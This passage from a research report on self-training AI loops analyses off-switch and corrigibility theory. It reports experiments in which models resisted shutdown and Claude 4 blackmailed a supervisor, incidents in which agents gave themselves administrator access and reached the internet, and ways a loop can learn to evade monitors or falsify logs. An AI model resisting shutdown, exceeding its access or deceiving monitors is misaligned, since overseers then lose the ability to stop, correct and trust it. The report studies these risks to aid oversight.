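In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked a model to make 600 such changes and write instructions for undoing each one. They tested the instructions from a range of starting conditions. In 197 cases the change was useful but the undo instructions failed, and ordinary repair attempts fixed none of them. Most of these failures occurred because the undo commands covered settings, prompts and tools but not files or network connections. Even a program with full information could reverse only 48 of the 197 changes with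 those commands. A larger set of commands made 191 reversible.

When the original commands were sufficient, the model still needed to know exactly what it had failed to restore. This information raised its success from 0 to 38 out of 48. It is therefore safest to test the undo instructions before the change takes effect, because the missing information may be gone afterwards. Even a perfect undo covers only the agent's own system, so it can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again.

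Training data can also bring a fault back. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* describes how a self-training loop writes a fault into the model's weights, and the changed model then produces data that reinforces the fault. If the operators of Dodgson and colleagues' storage loop had restored an early version of the model but kept the later data, the next round of training could again have taught the model to fail on its first attempt.

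### When the reward rule is wrong

All these remedies rely on a test that scores the better version higher. If the test rewards the wrong thing, they hinder the repair. For example, if customer ratings had decided which version of Shao and colleagues' refund agent ran, a repaired agent that refused unreasonable refunds would have scored lower than the faulty one, and refreshing the scores would have brought the faulty agent back.

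Restoring an old model doesn't help either if the rule stays the same. If the operators in the earlier voting example reloaded the starting model and ran the loop again, the vote would push it towards the same wrong answer. They have to change the rule first. Then they can discard the scores and data that depended on the old rule, and retrain from a version of the model that the old rule hadn't yet affected.

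*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports the closest available experiment, though it studied models trained on pairs of better and worse answers rather than a self-training loop. These models were less likely to summarise a source faithfully if it opposed their usual position. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the gap in faithfulness between supporting and opposing sources was 22 to 26 percentage points after this training, depending on whether the model reasoned first. The researchers went back to the checkpoint from just before this training and repeated the training with pairs that favoured faithful summaries of opposing sources, which reduced the gap to 10.7 points. The checkpoint already had a smaller gap, so some of the fault probably came from earlier training, which this repair left untouched.

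In that experiment, people knew what was wrong with the old pairs and could write better ones. A closed loop can't detect such an error from its own scores, so a person has to notice it and change the rule. An agent that can influence its own training might resist the change, since its current goals came from the old rule.

A new rule can be wrong too, and it will affect every later version. Before switching, the operators could score the same past attempts under the old and new rules and read the pairs of attempts that the rules rank differently. If the rules disagreed on 2% of 10,000 pairs, the operators would have 200 pairs to read, each showing how the new rule changes what the agent learns.

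## Can the loop be stopped?

People usually have to stop a loop before they can repair it, but the agent may have reasons to prevent them from stopping it. Even an agent that cooperates fully can leave scheduled jobs running and passwords in use, and it may already have sent messages.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent would want to leave its own off switch working. In the paper's model, a robot considering an action can act at once without a human check, switch itself off, or tell a person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but isn't sure what that is.

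Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. The person knows which it is. The robot's options are then worth

$$\begin{aligned}\text{act at once:}&\quad 0.6\times10+0.4\times(-20)=-2,\\ \text{switch off:}&\quad 0,\\ \text{wait:}&\quad 0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6.\end{aligned}$$

Waiting is best because the person blocks the action only when it would do harm. More generally, if $U$ is the action's value and the person always decides correctly, waiting beats the robot's next best option by

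$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}.$$

The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. Here they are 6 and 8, so waiting gains 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is above zero whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action helping and some to it doing harm.

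Real people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6-14e$, which stays above zero until the person is wrong 43% of the time. As the robot grows more confident that the action is good, it tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
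|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Above these error rates, the robot in the first row would switch itself off, and the others would act without asking. A robot that is certain of its action's value gains nothing by waiting, even for a person who never makes mistakes. If acting is worth 10 and the person wrongly stops the robot 5% of the time, waiting is worth 9.5, so the robot does better by disabling the switch.

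A robot is sometimes right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain will bypass people just as readily as one with good grounds for certainty.

When their calculations allow for human mistakes, they assume that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice then depends on five statistics.

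### When the reward comes from the agent itself

In the off-switch game, the robot learns something about the value it is trying to maximise from the person's decision. An agent that scores itself may not learn this way. Suppose an agent in Dodgson and colleagues' storage loop isn't sure how much space it would gain by deleting a folder, and a person stops it because the folder holds the only copy of someone's records. The agent learns nothing about how much space it would have gained, so it has no reason to wait for such decisions.

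Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this case as a person who allows the action with probability $p$, regardless of its value. Waiting is then worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. With the numbers above and $p=0.5$, waiting is worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. If the action were worth 4 on average, waiting would be worth 2, and the robot would do better to act. An agent that is uncertain about its reward therefore has reason to defer to people only if it also believes they know something about that reward.

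A self-scoring agent would have this belief if it treated its own score as a fallible estimate of what people want. In Jiang's notation, it would try to increase $R$, the idealised reward, and treat $V$ as evidence about $R$. Designers could try to build in this belief before the loop starts, but the loop might then erode it. Rewards such as Intuitor's self-certainty make a model more confident without giving it any new evidence. Nobody has shown that this confidence about the next word leads to confidence about human wishes. If it did, the agent would move down the table towards the row where even rare human mistakes are a reason to bypass the switch.

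An agent that tries to preserve its goals has a further reason to resist being stopped, since people often stop a system to change it. But in most existing loops an optimiser shapes the agent's behaviour, so what the agent learns when people stop it also matters.

### What an agent learns from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, describes a robot that can sort boxes indoors or get a larger reward for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, it may learn to stay indoors.

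Suppose sorting is worth 6 and fetching is worth 10, and the robot gets nothing when a person sends it back. What it learns depends on how it estimates the value of going outside. Sarsa and Q-learning are two standard learning rules. Both move the estimate for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ towards a target:

$$\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma Q(s',a'),\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b).$$

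Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, $Q$ is the current estimate of an action's value, and $\gamma$ weights the future as before. Sarsa uses $a'$, the action the robot takes next. On half the trips that action is the forced return, so with $\gamma=1$ Sarsa values going outside at 5 and learns to stay indoors. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, whether or not the robot gets to take it, so it values going outside at 10 and continues to go.

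Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. They proved that Q-learning has this property, provided the interruptions still let the agent explore enough. Sarsa gains it with a small change, calculating the target with the action the agent would have chosen for itself.

The result holds only if the system records an interruption as a change in what the robot did. If the system instead records that the robot tried to fetch a box and got nothing, Q-learning will also lower its estimate of the value of fetching.

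Many loops that train language models score an attempt as a whole, so the operators have to decide what to do with attempts they cut short. If they give these a zero, the model learns to avoid whatever leads to a stop, including being noticed.

Discarding the stopped attempts can also cause problems. Suppose a loop trains the model to imitate its successful attempts, as the storage loop does, and the model uses two equally successful methods half the time each. If people stop half the attempts that use the first method and none that use the second, the first method's share of the model's attempts falls to 33% after one cycle, 20% after two and 11% after three. This is good if the first method is harmful and the second is safe. But if both are harmful and the second is harder for the monitor to detect, the loop has trained the model to evade its monitor. If a realistic simulator is available,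 operators could avoid this by letting the stopped attempts finish there and scoring them as usual.

The drawback of safe interruptibility is that the agent learns nothing from being stopped and will try the same thing again. The off-switch game instead relies on the agent treating a stop as information about what people want. One way to get the benefits of both is to keep the stop out of the training data and have people change the reward rule once they understand what went wrong.

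### Corrigibility and its cost

Nate Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible in 2015 if it accepts correction in a broad sense. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions:

- It tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
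- It preserves their ability to correct or shut it down as the system changes.

The last condition is the hardest for a self-sustaining loop to meet because every cycle produces a new version. Soares and colleagues looked for a way to add a shutdown button to an agent's goals without otherwise changing its behaviour. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

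Indifference removes an agent's reason to block its shutdown button but gives it no reason to keep the button working. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 from continuing and 0 from shutting down, and its designers add a bonus of 10 for shutting down when asked. The agent now expects 10 either way. If carrying the button over to the next version reduces its reward by even 0.1, the agent has a reason to leave it out. The programs that Zhang and colleagues evolved dropped permission checks under similar pressure, because they needed more resources to run with the checks in place.

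In 2024, Elliott Thornley stated a narrower shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorem suggests that this combination is hard to get. For example, an agent might face a 50% chance that someone will press the button, which it can lower to 10% or raise to 90%. If it values continuing at 10 and shutting down at 0, leaving the chance at 50% is worth 5, lowering it is worth 9, and raising it is worth 1. The agent will therefore lower it. If it preferred to be shut down, it would raise it.

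The theorem rests on five fairly standard assumptions about choice and a sixth, that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so an agent that took it seriously might prefer to stop, much as in the off-switch game. An agent that respects people's wishes would also mind having tampered with the button after such a request, which contradicts the sixth assumption. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

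Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an aversion to tampering. Thorstad answers that this training is necessary only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. His answer is more persuasive for a model that starts out with a reasonable concern for people than for one that has scored itself for hundreds of cycles, because the loop may have worn away that concern.

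Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar reached a pessimistic result in a different way in 2023. They assumed that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. In a new situation, the agent can either shut down or move to a state it can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, then for any reward function that favours shutting down, swapping the rewards of these two outcomes gives an equally likely one that favours continuing. The more such states the agent can choose from, the less likely it is to shut down.

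Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because models generalise from what they have learned. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. This is a good objection to the theorem, but it doesn't show that a loop's training teaches the model to accept shutdown. A loop that trains only on programming puzzles gives the model no practice at this, and Thorstad agrees that it would be sensible to include such practice.

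Thornley's proposed solution is an agent that has preferences only between outcomes of the same length. It would rather do well than badly in a run of ten steps, and rather do well than badly in a run of a hundred, but it has no preference between the short run and the long one. It therefore has nothing to gain by prolonging its own operation. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents this way in simple grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could make the game last longer. They measured neutrality by

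$$-\sum_{l}\Pr(L=l)\log_2\Pr(L=l),$$

where $L$ is the length of the run. With two possible lengths, neutrality reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent picks each half the time. The agents came close to the maximum and also collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

This can greatly reduce performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and ten in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long run and gets ten. A fully neutral agent chooses at random and averages 5.5, yet it gets a perfect score for usefulness because it collects as many coins as possible at each length. Thorstad considers this a large sacrifice for solving a problem that may be less serious than its proponents think. He says Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

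The loss arises only when the agent controls how long it runs. If operators fix the length of each cycle and decide whether another begins, a neutral agent can spend all its effort on doing well in the time it has. Neutrality would be harder to maintain in a loop like the storage one, where an agent that runs longer can probably free more space and so earn more reward.

### Do current models stop when told to?

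Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 leading models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88–95% of runs.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. Instructing the models to comply reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if this interrupted the task only reduced Grok 4's rate to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

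Researchers at Google DeepMind then gave three leading models the strengthened instruction and explained that they could shut themselves down by carrying on to the next problem. Resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers gave the models a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them. This is hard to explain if the models were trying to preserve themselves, and fits better with confusion about which of two instructions mattered more.

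A 2025 experiment described by Thorstad looks more like deliberate resistance. Claude 4 read fictional emails indicating that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him into cancelling the shutdown. The experiment shows that a model can do this, but because the scenario was artificial, it doesn't show how often one would.

Thorstad concludes that such results are weak evidence of whether a model would resist being stopped when continuing would cause a catastrophe. He is right that none of the tasks involved serious harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model out of 13. But anyone running a loop also needs ordinary stops to work, and a model can fail to stop through confusion as well as self-preservation. In a group of 1,200 agents, roughly the number in the ExploitGym test, a 2% failure rate would leave about 24 running.

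These tests also used released models, not agents changed by a self-sustaining loop. Self-training weakened refusals in several experiments, and it could weaken compliance with shutdown too. Running Schlatter and colleagues' test on Absolute Zero's models before and after training would give a first indication of whether it does.

### Stopping without the agent's cooperation

An agent may not comply with an instruction to stop, so operators need a way to stop it from outside. Cutting off the computing power halts both training and the running copies, as long as the operators know where all the copies are. But the agent's passwords and access keys remain valid until someone cancels them, and any scripts it scheduled will still run after it is shut down.

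Axios reports that OpenAI's investigation into the Hugging Face attack found that earlier agent activity had left behind material for signing credentials. In a separate test, another internal model found it and gave itself new administrator access. If the operators had ended the first run without removing this material, the second model could still have used it.

Short-lived credentials reduce this risk. If a loop's access expires every day and only a person can renew it, the loop loses access unless someone does so. This works only if the agent can't issue credentials to itself.

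Stopping an AI system can't undo some of its effects. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that took freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. Pausing the agents doesn't remove the posts. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

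### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times between July and September. It described the first pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the restart of its largest run in *Path to Astra* (2026).

| What stopped | How long | What changed before it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, from July | Varied. Many were still paused on 18 August | New isolation controls, checked one workload at a time |
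| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Training of the most capable models, in late September | Until 1 October | Repairs to security flaws and no live internet access |

OpenAI continued smaller training runs while the largest was paused, and moved its safety research to the new environments first. This let it gather evidence about the models' behaviour before restarting the large run, but some models kept learning throughout.

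The summer pauses happened partly because of the attack and partly because OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that company policy required a pause at that level of capability. A threshold set in advance is useful because staff don't have to argue for a stop while a valuable run is under way.

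OpenAI has since applied the same idea to alerts like the one in June that didn't stop the ExploitGym run. Under the rule it described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The September incident tested this arrangement. On 20 September, a model in training found a way to send questions to a chatbot on the public internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), staff cancelled the run by hand about two and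 a half hours later. In that time, the loop in the earlier monitoring example, at 10,000 actions an hour, would have taken about 25,000 more actions and updated itself at least twice. Regular drills on harmless runs would show whether an automatic stop works before anyone needs it.

Days later, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also expected to pause again as AI develops. During the pause, teams of its agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found flaws that the company then fixed. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the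 evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

Most of the published reasons for restarting concern containment, meaning what an agent can reach and how quickly someone would notice. OpenAI also says it strengthened its alignment training and now requires more evidence of aligned behaviour. A self-sustaining loop needs both, because containment doesn't change what the loop rewards. If a loop has learned to cheat, it will keep learning to cheat after it restarts in a more secure environment. OpenAI seems to have recognised this in one case, since Diario TI reports that the company won't resume training the model involved in the September incident.

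### Pausing between generations

Anthropic took a different view. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August the company saw no need for a pause on its most capable models if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from that month to at least January. It said no incident had prompted the delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

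It also introduced a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help make later models more capable. This puts a gap between the cycles of the larger loop, in which one model helps build the next. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days.

In the earlier monitoring example, reviewers needed 15 days, about the length of Anthropic's wait, to be reasonably sure of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 actions. In 60 to 90 days, they would have about the same chance of seeing one that occurs once in 4,000 to 6,000. This helps only if the model does representative work during the wait. It could, because the rule exempts alignment, security and safety research, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

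Tech Trenches is sceptical of both measures. Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety research, and outsiders can't confirm when it had originally planned to start pretraining. The company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October. This is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk.

Neither company has stopped altogether. In November, OpenAI released new versions of its models while holding others back. Employees of both companies told Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control in internal tests. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays those interviews, reports that staff are discussing whether to keep future models inside the labs or stop training more advanced ones.

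## What must be logged and traced to make its goals legible?

Operators can stop a loop without understanding it, but they need to know why it misbehaved before they restart it. Much of the evidence exists only while the loop runs, so they have to decide in advance what to save. Good records let them trace a change in behaviour to its cause. Records also help with the harder job of making the agent's goals legible, meaning that an outside reader can state the goals from the evidence and use them to predict what the agent will do in new situations.

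### What to record in each cycle

The history in Jiang's notation holds versions, attempts and scores, but an investigator would need more. The table lists a minimum record for each cycle and a suggested writer for each part.

| Record | Contents | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The version that acted, its parent, and every part that differs between them | Training system |
| Tasks | Every task the loop proposed, including discarded ones and the reason for discarding them | Training system |
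| Actions | The full text of each attempt, with every tool call and its details | The agent's software and a separate logging program |
| Effects | Payments, emails, file changes and other results | The service where the effect happens |
| Reward | The exact scoring rule or judge prompt, and every score it gave | Scoring system |
| Training data | The attempts used in the update, and those filtered out | Training system |
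| Update | The method, settings and random seeds, and whether a gate accepted the result | Training system |
| Tests | Questions, answers and results for each version | Testers |
| Permissions | What the agent could do, who allowed it and until when | Permission system |
| Interventions | Who paused, approved, edited or restored something, and why | Control system |

The log must include the scores the loop actually used. Jiang points out that nobody can recover them from the attempts alone if the scorer is partly random, as a model acting as judge often is. A judge that gave a reply 9 out of 10 in June might give the same reply 6 when an investigator reruns it.

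Discarded tasks show what the agent stopped practising. Suppose a customer service agent always refuses unreasonable refunds at first, and the loop discards tasks that the agent always gets right. Training then no longer reinforces those refusals. Someone who could see only the remaining tasks might not realise that the loop had ever proposed the refund tasks.

The record also needs the full text of the model's attempts. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tried to find the individual attempts that had taught a model a behaviour. The training logs held only short fingerprints of those attempts, so Nautiyal had to generate new attempts to study.

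Saved models take up much more space than text. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a loop that saved one every hour would fill about 340 gigabytes a day. Operators could save every tenth version, together with the data, settings and seeds needed to rebuild the others. They should test rebuilding early, because a rebuilt model may not match the original exactly.

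### How a hash chain reveals changes

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before:

$$h_i=\text{hash}(h_{i-1},\,i,\,e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is entry number $i$ in the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission system for agents that uses this form.

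A toy version shows how the chain works. Let the hash be the remainder after dividing $7h_{i-1}+e_i$ by 97, starting from $h_0=1$. The log holds three refunds, and someone later changes the second from \$35 to \$25:

| Entry | Original refund | Original hash | Altered refund | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$20 | 27 | \$20 | 27 |
| 2 | \$35 | 30 | \$25 | 20 |
| 3 | \$15 | 31 | \$15 | 58 |

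If the person changes only the amount, the stored hash of 30 no longer matches it. If they correct that hash too, the third hash no longer matches. They can avoid both problems by recalculating every hash from the second entry onwards, which gives a consistent log that ends in 58. Only someone who had kept a copy of the original final hash, 31, would notice. The operators should therefore regularly send the latest hash to an outside party.

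This technique is older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents and describes its later use in public logs of website certificates. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that if a company keeps the whole log itself, outsiders still have to trust it.

A permanent log can still allow personal data to be deleted. In aiAuthZ, the chain covers a fingerprint of each message and the decision that followed, while the message itself is stored in a separate encrypted field, so operators can erase it later without breaking the chain. In a self-sustaining loop, erasing messages would also erase evidence about training, so operators should finish any investigation first.

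### Why the agent must not write the only copy

A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another such system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness. An agent's harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, usually writes the log as well. Dai and colleagues gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its log in 28 runs. In half of them it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification every time because the harness had calculated the hashes from the false entries.

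Dai and colleagues also kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded the messages to and from the model, the programs the agent started and the files it changed. Comparing the two accounts exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a harder test, with the comparison rules fixed before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for added or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

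Reading a log carefully is an unreliable way to tell whether it has been altered. One model identified 49% of altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. Human readers, voting in groups of three, identified 37% of altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones.

Logs can also be incomplete without anyone meaning to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left tool calls out of its logs in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. When a model sent several calls at once, for example, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

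*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that better analysis of an agent's own log can't make up for what the log omits. Two different histories can produce identical logs. In one, the agent made two approved payments. In the other, it also made an unapproved third payment and left it out of the log. Anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so they can't reliably confirm that every payment had approval. They may still be able to prove a violation, because one logged payment that is missing from a complete list of approvals is enough.

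A separate record of messages isn't enough either. In 11 runs, Dai and colleagues had the harness change a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it. The messages and the log then matched, and only the record of how the test program ended showed the change. The table therefore includes effects as well as actions, recorded where they happen, as in Zhang and colleagues' recovery experiments.

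### From an action to an agent and a person

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) propose agent identifiers, which show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and which one it is. An identifier can accompany everything an agent does, including its use of outside services, while a watermark covers only the text, images or sound the agent produces. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that identifiers also show which developer is accountable.

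AIMS, a draft internet standard from September 2026, links an agent's identity to its permissions. A separate server issues and records each permission. Under the draft, a user's click on "confirm" in the agent's own interface counts as authorisation only if the server has issued a matching permission. Zhao finds a gap in the draft's minimum log, which includes the action but not details such as an email's recipient. Investigators might learn that an agent had permission to send email, but not whether that permission covered the specific email they were investigating.

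In a self-sustaining loop, the name "refund agent" refers to a different agent after every cycle. The identifier therefore needs a version number that links to the record of the cycle, and a number for each running copy. Each copy also needs its own credentials. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, a mail server shows an email from an account that an agent shares with a person, and it is impossible to tell from the records which of them sent it.

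Finding the responsible person is harder if nobody approved the version that acted. The candidates are then the people who started the loop, wrote the reward rule or gave the agent its permissions. Records can show who did each, but people still have to judge how responsible each person is.

### From a behaviour to the training that caused it

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example had counted slightly more. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes it as a straight-line approximation around the trained model. The usual formula is

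$$\text{influence of } z \text{ on } x\approx-\nabla L(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z),$$

where $z$ is the training example and $x$ is the output to explain. The loss $L$ is high when the model finds a text unlikely. The gradient $\nabla L$ shows how the loss responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around their current values. If training on $z$ also makes $x$ more likely, the influence is negative because the loss on $x$ falls. Large models have far too many parameters for anyone to calculate $H$ exactly, so practical methods approximate it.

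Researchers can test estimates of how training data affects a model by retraining it on part of the data. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trains a model on 100 random subsets of the data and checks how well each attribution method ranks the results. Accuracy varies widely between methods. *MAGIC* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and actual results when random 1% portions of a 2-billion-parameter model's training data are removed, while earlier methods did no better than guessing in the same test.

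MAGIC's result comes from training on a fixed dataset, but a self-sustaining loop generates its own data. Removing an attempt from cycle 5 would change the agent that produces the data for cycle 6, which would in turn affect every later cycle. An estimate of the attempt's influence on a single update therefore leaves out its influence through later data.

Nautiyal's experiment comes closer to such a loop. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, first by showing it a few examples and then by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning gave a bonus to some of the early attempts that contained the answer, so Nautiyal knew which attempts had caused the behaviour.

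Existing methods mostly found the training steps in which the model learned anything at all. About 40% of the attempts they picked out were real causes of the behaviour, compared with 9% by chance, but ranking the steps by gradient size alone, with no reference to the behaviour, worked about as well. When Nautiyal looked for the responsible attempts within the steps where the model had learned something, no method did noticeably better than chance. Results for individual attempts also changed between training runs, and even when the same model generated a new sample.

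Removing suspected attempts and retraining gave much clearer evidence. In a closely similar set-up, removing the rewarded attempts reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other attempts changed nothing. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain because each run used only 20 test prompts, but the difference appeared in all three runs.

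*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) notes that exact checks of this kind don't scale. Finding one responsible attempt among 10,000 by leaving out each in turn could take 10,000 training runs. Removing half of the remaining candidates each time takes only about 14, but this works only if a single attempt was responsible. If 200 similar attempts taught the model the same behavior, removing either half would leave enough of them to teach it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* finds that such redundancy also hurts gradient methods.

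More precise measurements may help. Nautiyal found a consistent signal in all three runs by looking only at the tokens where the behaviour occurred, instead of averaging over the whole response. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a small model with an unusually simple behaviour, and it doesn't yet provide a method for finding the attempts responsible for the behaviour.

### From a behaviour to a changed part

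Finding which part of an agent is responsible is often easier. Suppose a new version has a new memory and a new prompt, and gives unwanted refunds in 30% of test conversations. Investigators can test all four combinations of old and new memory and prompt. The table shows the results they would see under three explanations.

| Parts in use | Memory alone causes refunds | Both new parts are necessary | Either new part is enough |
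|---|---|---|---|
| Old memory, old prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New memory, old prompt | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Old memory, new prompt | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| New memory, new prompt | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If the investigators restored only one old part at a time, they would miss the cause in the last column, because the refunds would continue whichever part they restored. Testing every combination avoids this, but the number of combinations doubles with each changed part, so five would need 32 tests, each with enough conversations to measure the rate.

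Swapping parts works well for prompts, memories and tools, but a neural network's weights are harder to divide. An investigator may find that the new weights are responsible and still need to work out which training attempts changed them.

### Following an unrequested refund

Suppose a customer service agent, like the one in Shao and colleagues' refund simulation, remembers what has earned high ratings and starts giving refunds that nobody requested. The figures below are invented, but each step uses a record from the first table.

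1. **Establish what happened.** Zhao recommends fixing the claim, the period, the records and the decision rule before looking at the evidence. The company decides to check whether every refund in June followed a customer's request. The payment service lists 212 refunds and the agent's log lists 209. The chat service has a complete copy of the conversations, and 31 of the refunds have no matching request. The claim is false, and the three missing log entries are a separate problem.
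2. **Find the version.** All 31 refunds came from version 61 or later. On 20 saved test conversations, version 60 gives no unrequested refunds and version 61 gives seven.
3. **Find the changed part.** Version 61 has a new memory and a new tool. The refunds appear with the new memory and the old tool, and disappear with the old memory and the new tool.
4. **Find the experience.** The memory contains a new note that refunds earn top ratings. The training record connects it to a conversation in which the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received five stars. When the company repeats the update without that conversation, the agent doesn't write the note.
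5. **Find the rule.** The score depended entirely on the customer's rating. It took no account of the cost, or of whether the customer was entitled to a refund.
6. **Find the people.** One manager approved the scoring rule. Another allowed the agent to issue refunds of up to \$100 without asking.

The company should change the rule as well as the note. If the chat service had lost a day's conversations, that day's refunds would remain unresolved, because a customer might still have made a request that doesn't appear in the surviving records.

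### One behaviour, many possible goals

The trace shows how the refunds began, but not what the agent is trying to achieve. The agent might aim for satisfied customers, high ratings or short conversations, or it might just be following its note. The written reward isn't enough to tell which, because several goals could have led to the same well-rated actions during training.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this ambiguity in a 2000 paper on inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Behaviour that is best under one reward function is still best when every reward is doubled. A reward that is always zero makes every behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with anything an agent does. Goals that differ in more important ways can also lead to the same action in every situation people have observed.

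Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem gets worse when the agent may be irrational. Let $\pi$ be the agent's behaviour, $R$ its reward function, and $p$ the planner that turns rewards into actions, so that

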